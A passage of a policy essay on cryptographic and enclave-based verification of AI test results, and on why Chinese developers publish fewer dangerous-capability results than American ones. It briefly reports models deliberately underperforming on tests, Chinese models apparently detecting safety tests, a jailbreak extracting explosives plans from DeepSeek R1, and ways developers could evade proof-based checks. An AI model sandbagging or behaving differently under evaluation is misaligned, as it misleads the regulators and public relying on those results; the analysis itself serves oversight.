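3. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a statement that the key belongs to this software.
4. The developer and the evaluator check the signature, then send the model and the test to the enclave in encrypted form. Neither can read what the other sent.
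5. The enclave checks both files against the commitments, runs the test and signs a statement containing the two commitments and the result. The statement goes into a public log.

This example adds the first step and the yes-or-no output. In the prototype, the enclave computes the fingerprints itself, and the scoring program can output any single overall result.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would publish the commitments C₁ and C₂ and prove that it knows a model W, a test T and random numbers r and s for which

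C₁ = commit(W, r), C₂ = commit(T, s) and score(W, T) < 40

The checker sees the limit, the proof and the two commitments. But whoever makes such a proof normally has to know every secret in it, so the developer would have to see the questions. That is fine for a company's own private test, such as Anthropic's CoBench. For an evaluator's secret test, the enclave is better because it hides the questions from the developer too.

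### Working systems and their costs

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results for many kinds of model. Their largest language model had 250,000 parameters, far too few to be dangerous, and proving each token it produced took about 46 minutes. They also considered two ways to publish the results. A developer could release the proof for every answer, but a rival could then train a copy of the model on the answers. Alternatively, the developer could publish only the overall score, with a further proof that it had calculated the score correctly, but this takes more computing and prevents outsiders from searching the answers for problems nobody had thought to test for.

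Proofs have become much faster since then. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider commits to a model once and can then prove that this model produced a given reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

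Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer can check a proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds. The team also wrote computer-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match exactly.

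*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system of the same name and compares it with FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Sable checks whole replies in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random sampling of tokens and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. Solberg intends the system for open-weight models and for checkers, such as auditors, that can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB.

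| System | Method | Model | Speed | Cost compared with running the model normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | Zero-knowledge proof | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | – |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Secure enclave | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.8 tokens per second | 2.2 times on the same kind of processor, about 48 times on a GPU |
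| FlashProve, November 2026 | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable, November 2026 | Proof that doesn't hide the model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens per second | 41 to 50 times |

The start-up Attestable announced its own zero-knowledge system in August. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company describes its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100 chip, and the system is limited for now to about 16,000 tokens.

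At these speeds, cost is no longer the main obstacle to proving results on simple tests. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, so proving a 1,000-question test with 4,096-token answers would cost about $64 for a model of that size.

#### The model in the proof and the model on sale

Rounding on ordinary AI chips can vary from one run to the next, but these proofs need arithmetic that always gives the same result. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to use only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time and scores 81.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original.

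The enclave prototype had a larger gap on MMLU. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while a less compressed version with a longer context scored 58.9% on a GPU. A developer could therefore prove that a compressed model scored below 55% even though the model it sells scored above that. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two are equally capable.

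Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that a proof should cover the model customers actually get. Song, an independent researcher, leaves that model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. If half the calculations are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is

0.5^105 ≈ 2.5 × 10^−32

Even with 2^64 attempts, a cheat would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding. So far, Song has applied the method mostly to small models.

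With these settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens without detection. Song designed the system to catch providers that secretly use a cheaper model to save money, a substitution that makes nearly all the calculations wrong. But a developer that wants to prove a low score might have to spoil only two answers in a hundred, for example if its model would score 41 and the limit is 40.

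#### Trust in the hardware

Enclaves can run ordinary software, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, warns that they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This weakness is serious if the enclave sits in the developer's own data centre, because the result is supposed to check the developer. The summary adds that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

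Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 1% chance of being broken. If checkers accept a result only when all three agree, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to forge one. But one broken enclave could be enough to leak the model, and the chance that at least one is broken rises from 1% with a single enclave to about 3% with three.

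#### From single replies to dangerous-capability tests

No developer appears to have published an attested result for a dangerous-capability test on a leading model. FlashProve proves individual replies to someone who can already read them, so a developer that wanted to hide the answers to a weapons test would need a second proof covering the scoring.

Results from tests of AI agents are even harder to prove. Astra's 29-hour browser attack must have involved far more text than either FlashProve or Sable can handle in one context. Its success also depended on how the browser behaved, so a proof about the model alone would not be enough. South and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem with a coding test, where hiding the code the model wrote would have required another proof that the code had run correctly.

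Pilot projects have concentrated on enclaves. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, used them for evaluations in a 2023 project, but Schnabl and colleagues say the project was hard to generalise or reproduce. At the May workshop, OpenMined presented a way to test a model without the developer sharing the model or the auditor sharing the test, which might contain classified information. AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published an attested result. According to the workshop summary, many of the approaches discussed are not ready for large-scale use.

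For now, Anthropic relies on people to do this work. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

### What rivals still learn

A cryptographic proof cannot show the public that a model scored below 40 without also revealing that limit on its capability to rivals. The proof hides only the exact score, and further proofs can narrow the range. On a test scored in whole points from zero, "below 40" leaves 40 possible scores. If the developer later proves that the same model scored at least 30, only ten remain.

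The choice of limit can also be a clue to the score. If a developer proves that one model scored below 40 and its successor scored below 55, a rival will suspect that the successor scored between 40 and 54, because otherwise the developer would probably have reused the old limit. A regulator could prevent this by setting one limit in advance and allowing one proof per model.

If everyone expects a proof for each new model, a missing proof suggests that the model scored above the limit. Song makes a similar point about replies, where a provider's ability to produce a proof may depend on the model's hidden calculations, so a failure reveals information about them.

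In theory, a developer could avoid this by always proving a weaker statement, that either the score is below 40 or a regulator has signed for the full results. The checker couldn't tell which was true. The public would know that any dangerous result had reached the regulator. Rivals would learn nothing about the score, but neither would the public, so a hospital would get no warning unless the regulator gave one.

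Proofs can also reveal details unrelated to the score. In the system built by South and colleagues, a proof reveals the model's general type of network. Proofs take longer for larger models, so the time a proof takes may indicate a model's size. If a developer publishes a commitment to each new internal model, rivals can count the models and see when each one appeared. Song's design addresses part of this problem by requiring that the size and timing of proofs not depend on anything secret.

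### What an attestation cannot establish

A developer can prove that it used certain instructions, tools and time limits, but not that the model would still have failed with better ones. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it could have proved that Astra did not succeed. The proof would also be valid if a model scored low because it deliberately underperformed.

Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, so that refusals don't lower the score, makes the result harder to verify if the developer made that version by retraining. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so customers could not match the test result to the model they use unless the developer also proved how the two versions are related. Filters that run separately from the model don't cause this problem, because the developer can switch them off without changing the weights.

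Nor can a proof show that the test measures the danger. South and colleagues wrote that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." A developer could commit to an absurdly easy or irrelevant test and prove a perfectly accurate score on it, much as a dummy warhead would match a dummy reference. With a public test, outside experts can point this out. With a secret one, everyone depends on the evaluator and the regulator who approved it. Even honest evaluators may fall behind, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

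A test result also does not show that the committed model is the one in use. FlashProve can help, because a customer can compare the fingerprint behind a reply with the one in the test result. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use the same method to check that a provider's chips are running approved models.

Proving every reply would be extremely expensive, but South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge a provider to prove replies chosen at random. The provider would have to give its replies before knowing which ones customers would challenge. At FlashProve's costs, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 to 9% to the computing bill. If a provider secretly used another model for a tenth of its replies, the chance that 100 random challenges would all miss this is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

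This works only for models whose replies reach outsiders. Anthropic could prove that Mythos had passed a test and was answering customers, but outsiders would still know nothing about Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff used. To show that no stronger model exists, a company would have to account for all of its computing power.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload, including the chips, user, model and data involved, and publish a breakdown by type of work. It argues that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with a million chips, that error equals 60,000 chips, more than enough to run a secret model. The breakdown would also show rivals what share of its computing power the company uses to make its models more capable.

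## American developers publish while Chinese developers publish little

Chinese developers can read everything that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about dangerous capabilities, but they publish very little of this kind themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those 31, the company published the result at or before launch.

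The count includes safety tests of any kind, so the share of models with dangerous-capability results is probably even lower. But the 857 releases probably include many minor variants, which an American company might not test separately either. The Chinese companies may also have run tests without publishing them.

### What each company publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies had published about their main models by early June. The nine include Zhipu, which now also calls itself Z.ai, Elon Musk's xAI, and the French company Mistral.

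| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Results and a conclusion about risk | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion |
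| Meta, Muse Spark | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion | Results and a conclusion |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores, but no risk level | Scores, but no risk level | Nothing |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | No details | One score, presented as performance | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

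The American companies have gaps too. One of the institute's reviewers wrote of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. OpenAI published no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, whereas Google ran a study with human participants for Gemini. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its main model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Mistral, a French company, published almost nothing and had the lowest overall grade.

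Chinese developers are more open about other things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on openness about everything from training data to the effects of their products. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That group averaged 36, while xAI scored 14. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek's R1 paper explained how to train a reasoning model after OpenAI had kept its method secret. Chinese companies are more open than American ones about how they build their models, but less open about what the models can do. A developer that wants to catch up can probably do more with a competitor's training method than with its test scores.

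Chinese developers have also published some safety results. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, nearly eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek rated the model on its own as moderately safe, at about the level of GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. But the evaluation mostly measured whether R1 refused harmful requests, not how much it could help an expert or a novice build a weapon.

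In China, research institutes have done the most extensive work on dangerous capabilities. In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a risk framework with warning levels and red lines, similar to Western companies' thresholds. The laboratory also published a report of roughly 100 pages on its tests of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The newsletter Import AI noted that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories.

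CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also tests models, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT classed the risk as controllable for one model, low for three and medium for nine. CAICT has found serious risks in its tests but usually publishes the results without naming the models, so outsiders can learn that some Chinese models are risky but not which developer needs to fix them.

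### Why Chinese developers publish less

The law explains part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. In the United States, California and New York have passed disclosure laws, and Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits. But OpenAI described GPT-4's dangers at length in 2023, before any of these laws existed, so American companies must have had other reasons to start publishing.

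Chinese companies also report to the state in private. They have to file their algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of public AI services before launch. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 5% of turnover or have their service suspended, so they have far more reason to satisfy the regulator than to inform the public. Officials may still not receive the results missing from the table, because if no national standard requires tests of weapons-related capabilities, a company could comply without running any.

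Resources are a weaker explanation. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Lü reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A company of Zhipu's size may be unable to afford a long laboratory trial or a team of outside biologists, but it can run a public hacking test. Zhipu ran one, CyberGym, on GLM-5 and published the score of 43.2% as evidence of the model's quality, but it published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

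Some people in China doubt the motives behind American warnings. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September, China Daily wrote that the purpose was "to blunt China's AI advance" (Morales 2026, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). That month, a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu spread widely in China. Liu took the effects of powerful AI very seriously but feared that a few companies, above all Anthropic, would control it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes Liu's view that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap. Someone who thinks this way may see releasing a model's weights as the responsible choice, and a report on its dangers as an argument for keeping it closed.

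Chinese companies also have reasons to avoid publishing alarming results. A developer that releases a model's weights can't make other people run filters on their copies, so if it reported a dangerous capability, it would have trouble explaining why it released the model. Publishing such a result could also give American officials evidence for new restrictions. *Red Lines*, from the Center for a New American Security, already treats systems from seven Chinese developers as a national security threat. An editorial note in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), describes such threats as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China.

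### How outsiders test Chinese models

Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models. For GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own servers with the settings Zhipu recommended, and reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters switched off.

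| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning browser flaws into attacks | – | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 43.8% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

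CAISI can use its tests to correct a developer's own account of a model. Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that no developer can train for.

DeepSeek's paper on V4 put the model three to six months behind the leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests, two of them not public, in five areas, and committed to the list before it had any results. It estimated that V4 was eight months behind.

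CAISI combined the test results using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

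*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American institutes, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points means little. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's code in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

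The institutes also tested safeguards, about which Zhipu had published nothing. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but in ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to help write an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Users who download a model's weights can also remove its tendency to refuse.

Outside testing also has weaknesses. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and nobody else can check its scores on private tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The firm Neo Research found this in Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Results also usually come out after the model is released. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 22 days after the release. *Red Lines* recommends that the US Commerce Department publish an assessment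 within 72 hours of each major release, but even that would be too late to stop people from downloading the weights. The Kimi K3 results came out seven days after the model's release, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

### Released models and internal models

The imbalance between the two countries is smaller than it looks from the publication figures, because outsiders can test open-weight models thoroughly. An American laboratory can run Kimi K3 as often as it likes and measure whatever it wants, which Zhipu can't do with Mythos. American developers may therefore know more about released Chinese open models than Chinese developers know about models like Mythos, even though Chinese developers publish no substantive system cards.

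The imbalance is almost total for internal models. Chinese readers had Anthropic's figures for Model 2 within hours, but no Chinese developer appears to have published a similar account of an internal model. Outsiders miss little if Chinese companies release their best models soon after training them, but would lose most of what they know about Chinese capabilities if those companies began keeping their best models closed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) believes that Chinese developers have already begun trying to turn the spread of their open models into revenue, which could give them a reason to close their best models.

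### The case for publishing anyway

Most of the benefits of disclosure don't depend on what other countries do. American hospitals can act on OpenAI's warnings about Astra, and courts and legislators can hold the company to its safety framework, whether or not Zhipu publishes anything.

Chinese developers also have better sources of information than system cards, because they can use American products and train on the outputs. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's report argues for penalties on such extraction, so it isn't a neutral source, but if it is even partly right, a published score adds little to what Chinese developers can already learn. The US government also publishes scores. Zhipu can learn from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 how far it is behind Mythos Preview, a model it could not buy.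 The report compares the two models on the same tests, with Mythos Preview's filters off.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures in general have so little effect on the race that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt the United States. This may not hold for every kind of disclosure, since a page of test scores is much less useful to a competitor than the details of research bottlenecks that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

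American companies might also set an example, though so far it seems to have influenced what Chinese companies promise more than what they publish. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese firms had made safety promises similar to those of Western companies, and thought this could become an informal basis for international rules. The Shanghai framework also borrows the idea of capability thresholds. But a year and a half after that article, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu still had no published safety frameworks, and the SemiAnalysis count suggests that few companies report results.

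### The case against publishing alone

Chinese developers can read published American results to see which capabilities are achievable and choose their next targets accordingly, while American companies have to guess what Chinese developers are doing internally. This is a serious problem if both sides want to slow down. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. If only American companies disclosed their results, Chinese companies could check whether American companies were keeping to the pause, but American companies could not do the same.

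Publishing without conditions also gives the other side no reason to reciprocate. Suppose the United States gains 5 units of benefit at home by publishing and loses 3 by helping China, for a net gain of 2 whatever China does. China, where officials can get information privately, might gain only 1 at home by publishing and lose 2. Suppose also that each country gains 4 from reading the other's results. If only the United States publishes, it gets 2 and China gets 4.

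China has no reason to believe an American threat to stop publishing unless China publishes too. The United States would lose 2 by carrying it out, and state laws require companies to publish anyway. If China did believe the threat, it would publish, getting 3 (1 − 2 + 4) instead of nothing, and the American total would rise to 6. American companies could bargain only with information they would otherwise keep secret, such as detailed results for internal models.

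This is a fairly weak argument against publishing, because in the example the United States is still better off publishing alone than not publishing. It holds only if disclosure helps a competitor more than it helps the public at home, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Why transparency can threaten a state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why states that would both gain from limiting their weapons usually fail to agree. Each needs to see enough of the other's activities to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack or outcompete the other. They can agree only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without making the inspected state insecure. In one of the paper's cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, leaders feared that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn how to attack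 the regime.

A simple example shows how narrow the acceptable range can be. Let t be the share of a country's AI work that inspectors see, and suppose that it is also their chance of catching a violation. Cheating gains the country 10 if nobody notices and costs it 20 if someone does. The country will comply if

10 × (1 − t) < 20 × t

which means that t must be above a third. Now suppose that the agreement is worth 6 to the country and that inspection costs it 15t in exposed secrets. It will accept inspection only if t is at most 0.4. Any level between a third and 0.4 works. If the secrets were twice as sensitive, the country would accept no more than 0.2, and no agreement would be possible.

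Leading and trailing AI developers have different secrets to protect. Anthropic worries about revealing how it makes progress and what holds it back. DeepSeek openly admits that it is behind, so its test scores are probably not its most sensitive information. An audit of its computing power would be more threatening, because it would show which chips DeepSeek has and where it rents others, and American officials could use this to tighten export controls. But an inspector would need such an audit to be sure that a developer isn't hiding a stronger model.

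Test results for released models reveal much less. CAISI can already measure an open model's capabilities without anyone's consent, so a Chinese developer that published its own results for that model would reveal little new.

### What could make disclosure mutual

American and Chinese companies could start by sharing information that protects both countries, such as jailbreaks that work on everyone's models. Their arrangement could resemble the information-sharing agreement American companies already have through the Frontier Model Forum, although the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found that it was unclear how they use it.

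The United States and China could then agree on common test questions and scoring rules. CAISI, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT already test models from several developers. Under such an agreement, each country could have its own institute test its companies' internal models and report only whether any had reached a given level. Neither country would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but each would have to trust that the other's institute had tested the strongest model and reported the result honestly.

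Chinese regulators could also change Chinese companies' behaviour quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, these companies often comply with draft rules before the rules take effect. If the Shanghai draft became a national standard and required companies to publish their results, DeepSeek and Zhipu would probably follow it.

Customers also have some influence over whether Chinese developers publish. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. A bank or cloud provider could refuse to run a model until its developer had published results from tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that wanted the business would then benefit from publishing, even if its government and American competitors offered nothing in return.
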